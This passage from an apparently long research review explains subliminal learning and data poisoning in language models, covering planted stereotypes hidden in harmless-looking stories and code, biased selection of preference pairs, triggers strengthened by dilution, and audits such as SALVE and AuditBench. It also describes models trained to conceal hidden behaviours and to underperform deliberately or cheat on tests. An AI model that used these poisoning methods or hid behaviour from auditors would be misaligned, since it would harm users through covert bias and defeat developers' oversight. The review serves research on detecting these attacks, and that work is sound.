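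Training on 500,000 different sequences closed the gap, and the preference passed strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 sequences still showed a weaker preference than those trained twice on 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions on training favour simple changes to a model. A student with few restrictions and little data can memorise the sequences one by one. A restricted student, or one with too many sequences to memorise, does better by learning to behave as if it loved cats, a single change that accounts for all the sequences. Rank-256 students barely picked up a preference without a penalty on the size of weight changes but acquired it with one, which supports this idea. This is awkward for developers, because LoRA and weight penalties also gave some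 protection to a student's existing knowledge in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

Other evidence suggests that LoRA is not essential. Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a trait that students had learned from number sequences also changed the pictures they generated, and this still happened for most students at ranks 64 and 256. Feng's team and Tang's obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight.

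Feng and colleagues report results for each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, after excluding rates that made its answers incoherent. These results show that the effect can occur at every rank, but a developer who chose a learning rate for other reasons might see much less of it.

### Dependence on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues' other main finding has held up better. They varied the system prompt during training and testing, using the standard one that introduces the model as Qwen, a similar one that introduces it as ChatGPT, or no system prompt. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves.

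| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference was strong only when training and testing used the same named prompt. The teacher probably had little effect on the 19.9% and 18.8% in the middle column, because they are nearly equal for two students with different training. When the team switched off the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, the preference mostly vanished.

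Feng and colleagues' reply doesn't settle this point, since they tested their student models under the same default prompt used in training. The trait's dependence on the prompt offers limited reassurance, because many assistants run with the prompt their developer trained them on, and a safety test that used a different prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

### Is the limit in the data or in the student?

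Some models hardly show the effect, including Meta's Llama 3 models in the standard experiment. Either their number sequences carry no trace of the teacher's preference, or the student fails to learn from the traces. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts found that the student's failure to learn is the main cause. They could often recover a description of the teacher's hidden prompt from the sequences, even when training on those sequences had not changed the student.

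The researchers then changed how the student models learned in two ways. In one variation, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during both training and testing. In the other, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table of vectors a model uses to first represent each token. Both variations strengthened the effect and produced it in Llama 3 models that had shown little sign of it.

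Hu and colleagues argue that these changes let the student's training act more like learning a new system prompt, and the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. This fits with Nief and colleagues' finding that the trait becomes tied to words present in both training and testing, because extra tokens in the prompt give it more places to attach. It also means that one student training on a dataset without harm doesn't show that the dataset is safe, since another developer might bring the trait out by training a different student on the same data, or the same student in a different way.

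### A student may learn a neighbouring trait

All of these tests looked for the teacher's own trait, and so could miss a change in a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities as a favourite. They then measured how much each student's probability of naming every one of the 30 had changed, using the average of

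log(probability after training / probability before training).

A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's score for green more than its score for emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and training condition (75%), at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those 678, at least one of the traits that gained more was from the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar colour.

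The teacher's own trait came first in 25% of cases. With 29 competing traits, it would have come first in only about 3% if the gains were random. The measure favors rare answers, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 5% to 50%. Zhao and Zhong report that the overall pattern remained when they ranked the answers by final probability instead.

The student seems to learn the general area before the specific trait. Early in training, similar traits rose together, and the differences between them grew later. Similarly, Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a wolf-loving teacher often named the wolverine, which the researchers' search for the word "wolf" did not count. Someone who suspected a teacher of favouring one painkiller would therefore do well to ask its student about similar products too. However, nobody has yet tested whether preferences for brands spread as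 preferences for colours do.

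## Targeted social bias from harmless-looking text

A student model's fondness for owls is harmless, but a prejudice against a religious group, learned from stories that never mention religion, is much more serious because a reviewer who reads the stories finds nothing to object to. Research from 2026 offers a general explanation of how such a signal could build up during training, and describes an experiment in which a team planted chosen stereotypes.

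### How faint signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, base their explanation on a property of language models called log-linearity. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives an answer is roughly an inner product of two vectors:

log *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) ≈ ⟨φ(*s*), ψ(*x*, *y*)⟩,

where *s* is the system prompt, *x* the user's question and *y* the answer. An inner product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results. φ depends only on the system prompt, and ψ only on the question and answer.

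The vectors need only about 10,000 coordinates to cover a wide variety of texts. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture on the work, Shetty (2026) cites evidence that this structure is absent from untrained networks, develops during pretraining, and is consistent across models.

An instruction *s*, such as "favour this painkiller", shifts the first vector from φ(no prompt) to φ(*s*). If *v* is that shift, the instruction changes the log-probability of any answer by about ⟨*v*, ψ(*x*, *y*)⟩. This change should be large for an answer that praises the painkiller, and it is small but seldom exactly zero for an answer about cooking or travel.

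A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the small values matter. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and a large pool of answers has vectors (±0.1, ±1), with all four sign combinations equally common. The second coordinate stands for everything else the answer is about. The instruction would make each answer only about 10% more or less likely, too little for a reader to notice.

In a random sample of 10,000 answers, the positive and negative values mostly cancel. The total is typically around 10 on the first coordinate, in either direction, and around 100 on the second. But if someone keeps only answers with +0.1 on the first coordinate, the total for 10,000 of them is 1,000 on the first coordinate and still about 100 on the second. That total points almost entirely along *v*, even though none of the individual answers do.

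To connect this total with training, the researchers need one more assumption, which Syla and Li (2026) set out in notes on Shetty's lecture, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The assumption is that fine-tuning barely changes the ψ vectors and mainly moves φ(no prompt), the model's default, in a direction influenced by the total of the training examples. The student would then behave somewhat as if it had received the instruction. Syla and Li call this a working hypothesis, and it does not specify how many examples a particular behaviour would need.

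The same reasoning applies to the owl experiment. When a teacher writes number lists under an instruction to love owls, the lists are on average more probable with the instruction than without it. The average difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Each list therefore tends to have a slight bias towards owls, and this bias adds up over thousands of lists.

### Choosing from ordinary preference pairs

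If log-linearity holds, someone could bias a model by selecting records from an ordinary dataset, without generating any biased text, because the dataset already contains many records that lean slightly towards almost any behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on existing preference pairs collected for training helpful assistants. They used one model to estimate how strongly each pair leaned towards a target behaviour, kept the pairs that leaned most, and removed those directly related to the target.

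They then trained students on the chosen pairs and tested them without a system prompt. Depending on the target, the students mentioned a particular animal more often, replied in a foreign language even though all the training text was in English, or took on a malign persona. The effect also appeared in students whose architecture differed from that of the model that selected the pairs. Hu and colleagues later confirmed that training on pairs chosen this way strengthens the target trait more than training on a random subset.

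This makes the filter a more powerful way to introduce bias than the earlier painkiller example suggested. In that example, anyone who counted the brands could have noticed the slant. With this kind of selection, the remaining pairs need not mention painkillers, and the people or models that produced them did not intend the bias. An accurate record of where each pair came from would not reveal the bias unless it also included the rule that selected the pairs.

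Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on plain example answers than on preference pairs, because the answers in one dataset tend to resemble one another. In the toy example, if every answer had +1 on the second coordinate, 10,000 answers would total 10,000 on that coordinate, ten times the hidden signal. Preference pairs cover more varied directions. Training on them also depends on the difference between two answers to the same question, so much of what the answers share cancels out.

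The transfer between model families seems to conflict with the previous section, where number lists from one family had little or no effect on another. If log-linearity holds, ψ is roughly the same in every model, so some transfer should occur. Different models may represent ordinary prose more similarly than they represent lists of arbitrary digits, which could explain the difference.

### Planting a stereotype through stories and code

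Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether someone could use generated text to plant a specific social bias. They chose four stereotypes: that Muslims are dangerous, that poor people are lazy, that Black people are athletic rather than intelligent, and that men make better leaders. Their main students were three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each student's teacher came from the same base model as the student, but the team had first trained the teacher on bad advice to make it misaligned.

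Each teacher had a stereotype in its instructions while it wrote creative text and computer code. In a separate test, teachers wrote solutions to mathematics problems. Filters removed anything that referred to the target group, even indirectly. The remaining examples in the set targeting Muslims include a love story about two teenagers with magical powers and a short function that converts text to capital letters.

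Two safety classifiers flagged some of the creative text for violence and other dark themes, but none of it for the planted stereotype. A few answers were not harmless, though. One recommended Adolf Hitler's landscapes as inspiration for a nature poem, and another advised a horror writer to build a story on ethnic stereotypes. The stricter classifier labeled 92 of 14,800 creative examples unethical. Cho and colleagues don't report a version of the experiment without such examples, so the examples may have contributed to the effect.

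The team measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions with too little information to answer. A question might describe a rich man and a poor man near a shop where something went missing, then ask who took it. The only correct answer is "unknown". Each model receives a score called AccSc:

raw bias = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / (stereotyped answers + opposite answers)

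AccSc = raw bias × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 such questions, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. Its raw bias is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.6, so its score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) × 100 = 20. In this example, the score equals the surplus of stereotyped answers as a percentage of all the questions. A score of zero can mean either that the model always answers "unknown" or that its errors follow the stereotype as often as they go against it.

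The table shows how far each student's score rose above that of the original model.

| Stereotype and type of text | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims, creative writing | +46.3 | +35.4 | +26.8 |
| Poor people, creative writing | +21.9 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Black people, creative writing | +16.6 | +14.5 | +8.9 |
| Men, creative writing | +16.0 | +20.6 | +22.3 |
| Average, creative writing | +25.2 | +19.5 | +16.4 |
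| Average, code | +15.8 | +2.5 | +5.5 |

These figures are each student's highest score across all the points where the team tested it. Taking the maximum inflates noisy results, but the effect is modest for creative writing, where the averages after three passes through the data were 21.6, 19.3 and 13.5. The code result is much less stable, with Llama's average rise dropping from 13.2 after three passes to 4.5 after six.

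The religion test also appears to be small. All its scores are multiples of about 1.22, as 82 questions would produce, so the largest rise in the table is about 38 extra stereotyped answers. That is far too many to explain by chance in the sampling of questions, but differences of a few points between students mean little.

The change was mostly specific to the chosen group. After three passes, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points, while its scores for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0 on average. The change was less specific for gender, where Llama's score for men rose by 16.0 points but its scores for other gender groups also rose, by 8.4 on average.

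The bias also appeared in free-form answers. GPT-4o judged about 20% of the original Llama model's answers on religion, race and poverty to be biased. After the model was trained on the matching creative text, the figures rose to 47% for religion, 70% for race and 80% for poverty.

### Did general ability stay the same?

Someone who plants a bias would want the student to perform normally on standard tests, so that the developer has no reason to investigate. Cho and colleagues report almost no change in scores on science, mathematics and programming tests. For students trained on creative writing, the changes range from −0.12 to +0.05, which they describe as percentage points.

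That description is doubtful. On a programming test with a few hundred problems, one more wrong answer lowers the score by at least a tenth of a point, yet one reported change is −0.04. If the figures are fractions, the largest drop is 12 percentage points, on the science test, and a developer would probably notice it. The experiment is strong evidence that harmless-looking text can change a student's biases, but weaker evidence that the change would go unnoticed in routine testing.

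### What the effect depended on

Cho and colleagues repeated the creative-writing experiment on Llama with different teachers and instructions. The table shows the change in score after three passes through the data, averaged across the four stereotypes.

| Teacher | No stereotype in its instructions | Stereotype in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.9 | −3.4 |
| Misaligned | +4.7 | +21.6 |

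An ordinary teacher did not pass on the stereotype and slightly reduced the student's bias. The reason is unclear, but perhaps ordinary models tend to write against prejudiced instructions. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because ordinary teachers refused in only 8.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for misaligned ones, and the filters removed refusals.

The researchers attribute about 78% of the effect to the instruction and the rest to the teacher's misalignment. Their results make this split hard to justify, because the instruction had the opposite effect with an ordinary teacher, and the large increase came from combining the instruction with a misaligned teacher. The team mainly used bad advice on extreme sports to make teachers misaligned, but bad financial advice worked as well, so the source of the misalignment seems to matter little.

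Cho and colleagues call these conditions easy to satisfy, which may be true for an attacker, who can choose both the teacher and the instruction. A developer is much less likely to give a prejudiced instruction to a misaligned teacher by accident. The more realistic accident is giving ordinary instructions to a teacher whose misalignment is undetected. In that case, the average rise was 4.7 points, spread over groups instead of aimed at one.

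Text from another model family usually had less effect. After three passes, Mistral's score rose by an average of 19.3 points with text from its own family's teacher and 6.6 with text from Llama. OLMo's average rose by 13.5 points with its own family's text and fell by 2.7 with Llama's, because of a 14.7-point drop on gender. Some effects across families were still large, and Llama's text eventually raised Mistral's score for Muslims by 23.2 points, half the rise it produced in Llama itself.

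The largest student, Qwen3-32B, complicates the pattern. Llama's text raised its score for Muslims by 23.2 points, while text from its own family raised it by 11.0. Cho and colleagues suggest that the Llama teacher left a stronger signal because it wrote more freely about religion. Signal strength and the similarity between teacher and student probably both matter. Another project, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and other targets between model families.

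Qwen3-32B's scores for the other three stereotypes changed by between −6.2 and +3.4 points. The researchers say the scores had little room to change because the original model answered "unknown" to 94% to 100% of the questions. But the scores could have risen much further, since a model that always answers "unknown" scores 0 and one that always gives the stereotyped answer scores 100. A simpler explanation is that the training mostly failed to stop the larger model from answering "unknown". All of the student models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than leading models.

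### New prejudice or old stereotype?

The training text might give a student a new bias or strengthen one it had already learned from human writing. To test which, Cho and colleagues also planted reversed stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent. The original stereotypes had raised the share of biased free-form answers by 26 to 62 percentage points, while the reversed ones changed it by only 2.4 to 4.6 points.

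The researchers conclude that the bias was planted, because the reversed stereotypes had some effect and the main effect was specific to the target group. Neither point is decisive. An instruction that names one group could strengthen a stereotype the student already has about that group without affecting other groups. Ordinary stereotypes also had a much larger effect than reversed ones, which suggests that most of the effect came from strengthening stereotypes learned in pretraining. The researchers partly accept this, since they explain the gap by saying that fine-tuning amplifies directions that pretraining already supports.

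If that is right, the method is more dangerous when used to reinforce familiar prejudices than for arbitrary aims. Someone might easily strengthen an old stereotype about poor people but struggle to make a model prefer an obscure painkiller that few web pages mention.

Mathematics solutions produced no meaningful rise in scores. The largest increase was 2.5 points, and all of Llama's scores fell, by as much as 26.8 points for Muslims. Cho and colleagues reason that a teacher has little freedom in what it writes when solving a mathematics problem. This explanation can't hold in general, because Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through written reasoning about mathematics. The mathematics teachers were also larger models than those in the main experiments, so the subject wasn't the only difference.

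Llama's large falls are also a reason for caution about the measurements, because fine-tuning can evidently move a BBQ score by more than 20 points in a direction nobody intended. A rise is therefore convincing only when compared with a control model trained on similar text without the stereotype. Creative writing has such a control, and its average change was only 0.9 points.

### When clean data strengthens a hidden effect

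Cho and colleagues trained their students only on text from a biased teacher, whereas a developer would usually mix bought or downloaded data with other examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where this mixing strengthened the hidden effect, though a developer might expect it to do the opposite. The title refers to homeopathy's claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

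In the clearest case, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts in which the user gave a particular name. A Qwen3-8B student trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. Adding 100,000 lists from the same teacher model without the German instruction made the student answer in German 72% of the time when the user gave that name, and never otherwise. Training equally long on the original 5,000 lists had no effect, so the extra training time was not the cause.

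A second experiment concerned misalignment. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt told an assistant to care only about passing, and the assistant cheated on small tasks to satisfy a grading rule. This is inoculation prompting, described earlier as a defence against emergent misalignment. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

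| Training data | Misaligned answers, prompt from the cheating examples |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Cheating examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% general instruction data (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% mathematics problems | 6.0% |

Every training set had 970 examples, so the set that gave 15.7% had only a fifth as many cheating examples as the set that gave 6.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the student trained on the 20% mixture with similar tasks gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, about the same as the original model, so a developer who tested only that prompt would have seen no problem. The figures for trained students use the highest rate in each run, as in Cho and colleagues' main table.

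Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned number lists, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the German instruction. Training favours small changes to the model, and because the task is a much larger part of the input than a single name, the smallest change links German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the student answers them in English.

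The clean lists contain the task but neither the name nor any trace of German. This rules out the task as the explanation, so training links German to the name instead. Similarly, if everyone who fell ill at a restaurant had eaten both the fish and the sauce, either could be the cause. But if a hundred others ate the fish without the sauce and stayed well, the sauce is the more likely cause.

In the regression model, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

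*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *mN*)],

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *m* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 1,500 closely matched clean examples raises it to 44%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (*m* = 0), *L* stays at 3% however much of it there is.

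The formula also explains two other results. A student needed only about 500 poisoned lists to pick up the German habit, even when they were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, because *c*/*P* stays large when *P* is small. When the team removed the names from the prompts, the effect vanished in all nine versions tested, since nothing then distinguished the poisoned lists from the clean ones. The lack of such a distinction may also explain why clean data weakened the effect in an earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, where replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher's output nearly stopped a trait from passing to the student.

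The regression model's formula can't explain how Google's Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models and data the researchers built themselves, and did not include social bias. It is therefore unknown whether mixing in clean stories would weaken a bias like the ones Cho and colleagues planted, or tie it to some feature of the biased stories.

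A supplier's dataset may show no problems in a trial run on its own, but cause harm once a developer mixes it with their own examples. The trigger could be a name that an attacker chose, but it could also be a template that only one supplier uses, or the inoculation prompt itself. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

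## Detecting hidden bias in data and in trained models

A planted bias, unlike a false claim about warfarin, may exist only as a small shift across thousands of records. Suppose a bias raises some measurement of each record by 0.02 on average, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 across records. Someone guessing from one record whether a dataset is biased or clean will be right about 51% of the time. Averaging 10,000 records raises that to about 98%, because the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.005.

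This helps explain how the planted stereotypes in Cho and colleagues' experiments got past a keyword filter, a judge model and two safety classifiers, all of which check records one at a time. A stricter filter of the same kind would delete biased and clean records at nearly the same rate. The more promising tests measure a whole dataset or examine the model trained on it.

### Screening a dataset for a suspected bias

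Cho and colleagues also proposed a test based on log-linearity. Like the owl-loving teacher's number lists, answers written under a biased instruction should on average be more probable with that instruction than without it. For each answer, the test calculates

*w* = log *p*(answer | question, suspected bias) − log *p*(answer | question),

and then averages *w* over the dataset. The average means little by itself, since almost any sentence placed before a question changes the probabilities. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with 20 control sentences that had the same grammatical form but neutral content. One control for the stereotype about Muslims says that volcanoes are powerful and unpredictable. The final score is

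*z* = (average for the suspected bias − mean of the control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages,

and the test flags a dataset when *z* is above 3. If the suspected bias has an average of 0.08, and the control averages have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.015, then *z* = (0.08 − 0.02)/0.015 = 4, and the test flags the dataset.

The table gives the scores for text from Llama, Mistral and OLMo teachers, in that order.

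| Stereotype | Biased creative writing | Biased code | Clean creative writing | Biased sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 10.8, 7.7, 7.5 | 11.0, 7.7, 3.6 | 1.3, −0.6, 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Black people are athletic rather than intelligent | 6.0, 3.9, 6.2 | 6.3, 5.7, −0.1 | 1.3, 0.7, 2.2 | 5 of 6 |
| Poor people are lazy | 4.7, 4.5, 2.6 | 5.2, 2.5, −0.8 | 2.4, 0.1, 1.9 | 3 of 6 |
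| Men make better leaders | 2.3, 3.4, 1.2 | 1.7, 1.3, −0.8 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 | 1 of 6 |

The test caught 15 of the 24 biased datasets and flagged none of the 12 clean ones. But 12 clean datasets are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 22%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms.

The clean scores are also too high. They should centre on zero, but they average 1.2, and 11 of the 12 are positive. This may be because stories are mostly about people, while the control sentences were about volcanoes, glaciers and owls. A sentence about people may make a story more probable whatever it says about them. Neutral control sentences about people might correct this.

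Stronger biases were easier to detect for the stereotype about Muslims, as Cho and colleagues report, but not for the one about men. Creative writing from the OLMo teacher raised its student's bias towards men by 22.3 points, yet the writing scored slightly lower than OLMo's clean text. Code from the Mistral teacher scored 7.7 for the stereotype about Muslims but raised its student's bias by only 2.4 points. The score seems to detect traces of an instruction, and it predicts poorly how much harm the data will do. Lowering the threshold to 2.4, just above the highest clean score, would have caught only two more datasets.

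A developer who bought the data might also be unable to use the test properly, because they may not know which model wrote the data. Each model in the experiment scored text from its own family. When a model from another family did the scoring, clean data scored as high as 6.15.

The test also requires developers to choose a specific bias to check for. They could test for a long list of stereotypes, brands and political causes, but if each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 tests will produce about one false alarm even on a clean dataset.

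### Recovering a hidden instruction without a suspect

SALVE, the method by which Hu and colleagues recovered hidden prompts from number lists, needs no suspect. It relies on the fact that, of all possible system prompts, the one the teacher actually had makes its answers most probable on average. For any other prompt, the average loss is higher by the KL divergence between the model's answers under the two prompts, the same measure that distillation minimises. The best-fitting prompt should therefore reveal the instruction, but nobody can try every possible text. SALVE looks for a good approximation in three steps:

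1. It learns a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that takes the place of the words in a system prompt. Training adjusts the vectors to make the dataset's answers as probable as possible and leaves the model itself unchanged.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The vectors are not words, but the model can often put their content into ordinary language.
3. It builds the wording sentence by sentence. In each round, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four drafts, and SALVE keeps the four results that best fit a sample of 256 records. At the end, it returns the best-fitting draft from any round.

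Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The wording it recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also turns a soft prompt into words, did so in 17, and seven other prompt-search methods never did. Several of those seven found strings that fitted the numbers fairly well but were gibberish. Much of SALVE's advantage therefore comes from having the model produce readable text.

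The wording was a good substitute for the original instruction. With it as the system prompt, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instruction and 5% under the default prompt.

They then used the selection method described in the previous section on 740,000 ordinary preference pairs, choosing 25,000 that leaned towards sycophancy and another 25,000 that leaned towards malice. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. An auditor model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and a judge checked whether any guess was right. They repeated the guessing and judging ten times for each prompt.

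For sycophancy, the auditor succeeded in at least eight of the ten tries for 9 of the 15 prompts, and in at most one try for 5 others. Every model produced at least one of the 9 successful prompts, so running SALVE several times is worthwhile. Four of the five models were unrelated to the one that selected the data, which is encouraging for developers who don't know where a dataset came from.

Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost always scored near zero. The main exception was an empty prompt, from which the auditor guessed sycophancy in four of ten tries. Sycophancy is a common failing in language models, so an auditor with five guesses may include it without evidence.

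The method has weaknesses that matter for planted bias:

- It was much less reliable when a steering vector, instead of a system prompt, gave the teacher its preference. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it considered a draft that named the animal but rejected it for one that fitted the data better.
- Recovered prompts can contain invented details. One prompt about sycophancy digressed into a warning about carbohydrates.
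- A single prompt can describe only the strongest patterns in a dataset. If 1% of a medical dataset favoured one painkiller, the best-fitting prompt might simply describe a careful medical assistant.

Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a hidden effect, and they didn't test social stereotypes. When they diluted the biased number lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration of biased lists at which students began to favour it. This suggests checking each supplier's data separately before mixing it, especially because clean data can strengthen some hidden effects.

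### Tracing a bias to its records

Data attribution estimates how much each training record pushed a model towards a particular behaviour. It often uses the record's gradient, the direction in which training on that record would change the model. If an audit has already revealed a bias, attribution could help the developer find and remove the records responsible.

There is little evidence yet that analyzing gradients can detect hidden bias in data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that when a steering vector gave a teacher its preference, the gradients of the teacher's text correlated linearly with that vector. The researchers consider this promising for auditing data. However, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector while students of prompted teachers did not, so the result may not extend to a teacher with a biased system prompt. An auditor would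 also need the vector, or an estimate of it, to make the comparison.

Attribution works best when a bias is concentrated in a few influential records, as in some of the research on bad advice described earlier. If 10,000 records all push a model slightly in the same direction, ranking them will not identify any one record as the cause. Averaging each supplier's scores might work better. With the figures from the start of this section, this would clearly expose a supplier of 10,000 biased records, but the average for a supplier of 100 would be indistinguishable from noise.

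Even combining these checks may leave a bias in place. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted preference survived every data-level defence they tried, and they recommend also auditing the trained model.

### Questioning the trained model

A developer can look for hidden bias in a trained model's behaviour, which is fairly easy when the developer knows what to ask. In 100 questions like those in the earlier example of three equally suitable painkillers, a fair assistant would name each brand about 33 times, give or take 5, so a count of 50 for one brand would be hard to miss. A developer who ran the BBQ benchmark before and after training would probably have noticed the largest stereotypes that Cho and colleagues planted, because BBQ covers those groups. The benchmark would not reveal the painkiller bias, because it has no questions about painkillers.

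Broad questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" need less prior knowledge but produce more false alarms. Draganov and colleagues put questions like this to models with a planted preference, and a judge model flagged every evaluation as suspicious. It also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

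An automated investigator can explore more subjects than a person could. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to hold many conversations with the model being tested and another to score the transcripts. In Draganov and colleagues' audits, Petri's scores for biased models barely differed from those for the clean one. Its standard scenarios mostly concern harmful conduct such as sabotage, so it might easily miss a mild preference for a country or a brand.

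*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been further trained not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was inserting coded messages about AI welfare into text when the model believed it was generating synthetic data. A small Claude model investigated each model and ended with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

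The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. Giving it summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the success rate to 30.9%. The rate was 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of audits when models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The rate was only 22.2% when models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. Most alignment data consists of example answers, so the lower figure may be closer to what a developer should expect. A more capable investigator would probably do better. But every model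 in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

### Examining and amplifying internal differences

Tests of a model's internal activity might reveal a bias that rarely appears in its answers. In *AuditBench*, these tests helped the investigator find some behaviours. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Five internal tests raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest group.

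Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools badly. In one case, the internal features of a model that cheated on coding tests pointed to the input format of programming competitions. Despite this directly relevant clue, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding problems and missed the cheating. False leads also wasted its time. A steering vector meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

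Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning filters out much of what the two versions share. In a study by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an investigator with this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than one that could only ask questions. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a bias mixed into a large and varied dataset may be harder to detect.

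Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They built nearly 600 models with known behaviours from one base model, then trained a single add-on to make each model report its own behaviour. On AuditBench, an investigator with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The real lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool.

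The add-on gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but it also produced false reports. In one test, 33.0% of responses from two models that were deliberately underperforming reported this behavior, but so did 15.8% of responses from similar models that were not. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would need to compare rates over many responses.

Researchers can also amplify a hidden preference until ordinary questioning reveals it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta that almost never showed up on other subjects. They then trained a very small add-on to make the original model imitate the biased one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learns the most consistent difference. With the add-on, the original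 model shows the preference openly, even in answers about other subjects.

| Model and hidden preference | Petri sessions that found it before | Petri sessions that found it after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The team rewrote Petri's instructions for this experiment so that it would look for preferences, which may be one reason it did better than in Draganov and colleagues' audits. Larger add-ons worked less well because they also learned to keep the preference out of unrelated answers. The method still exposed a model's preference for owls in 28 of 30 sessions after the team trained the model further on mathematics.

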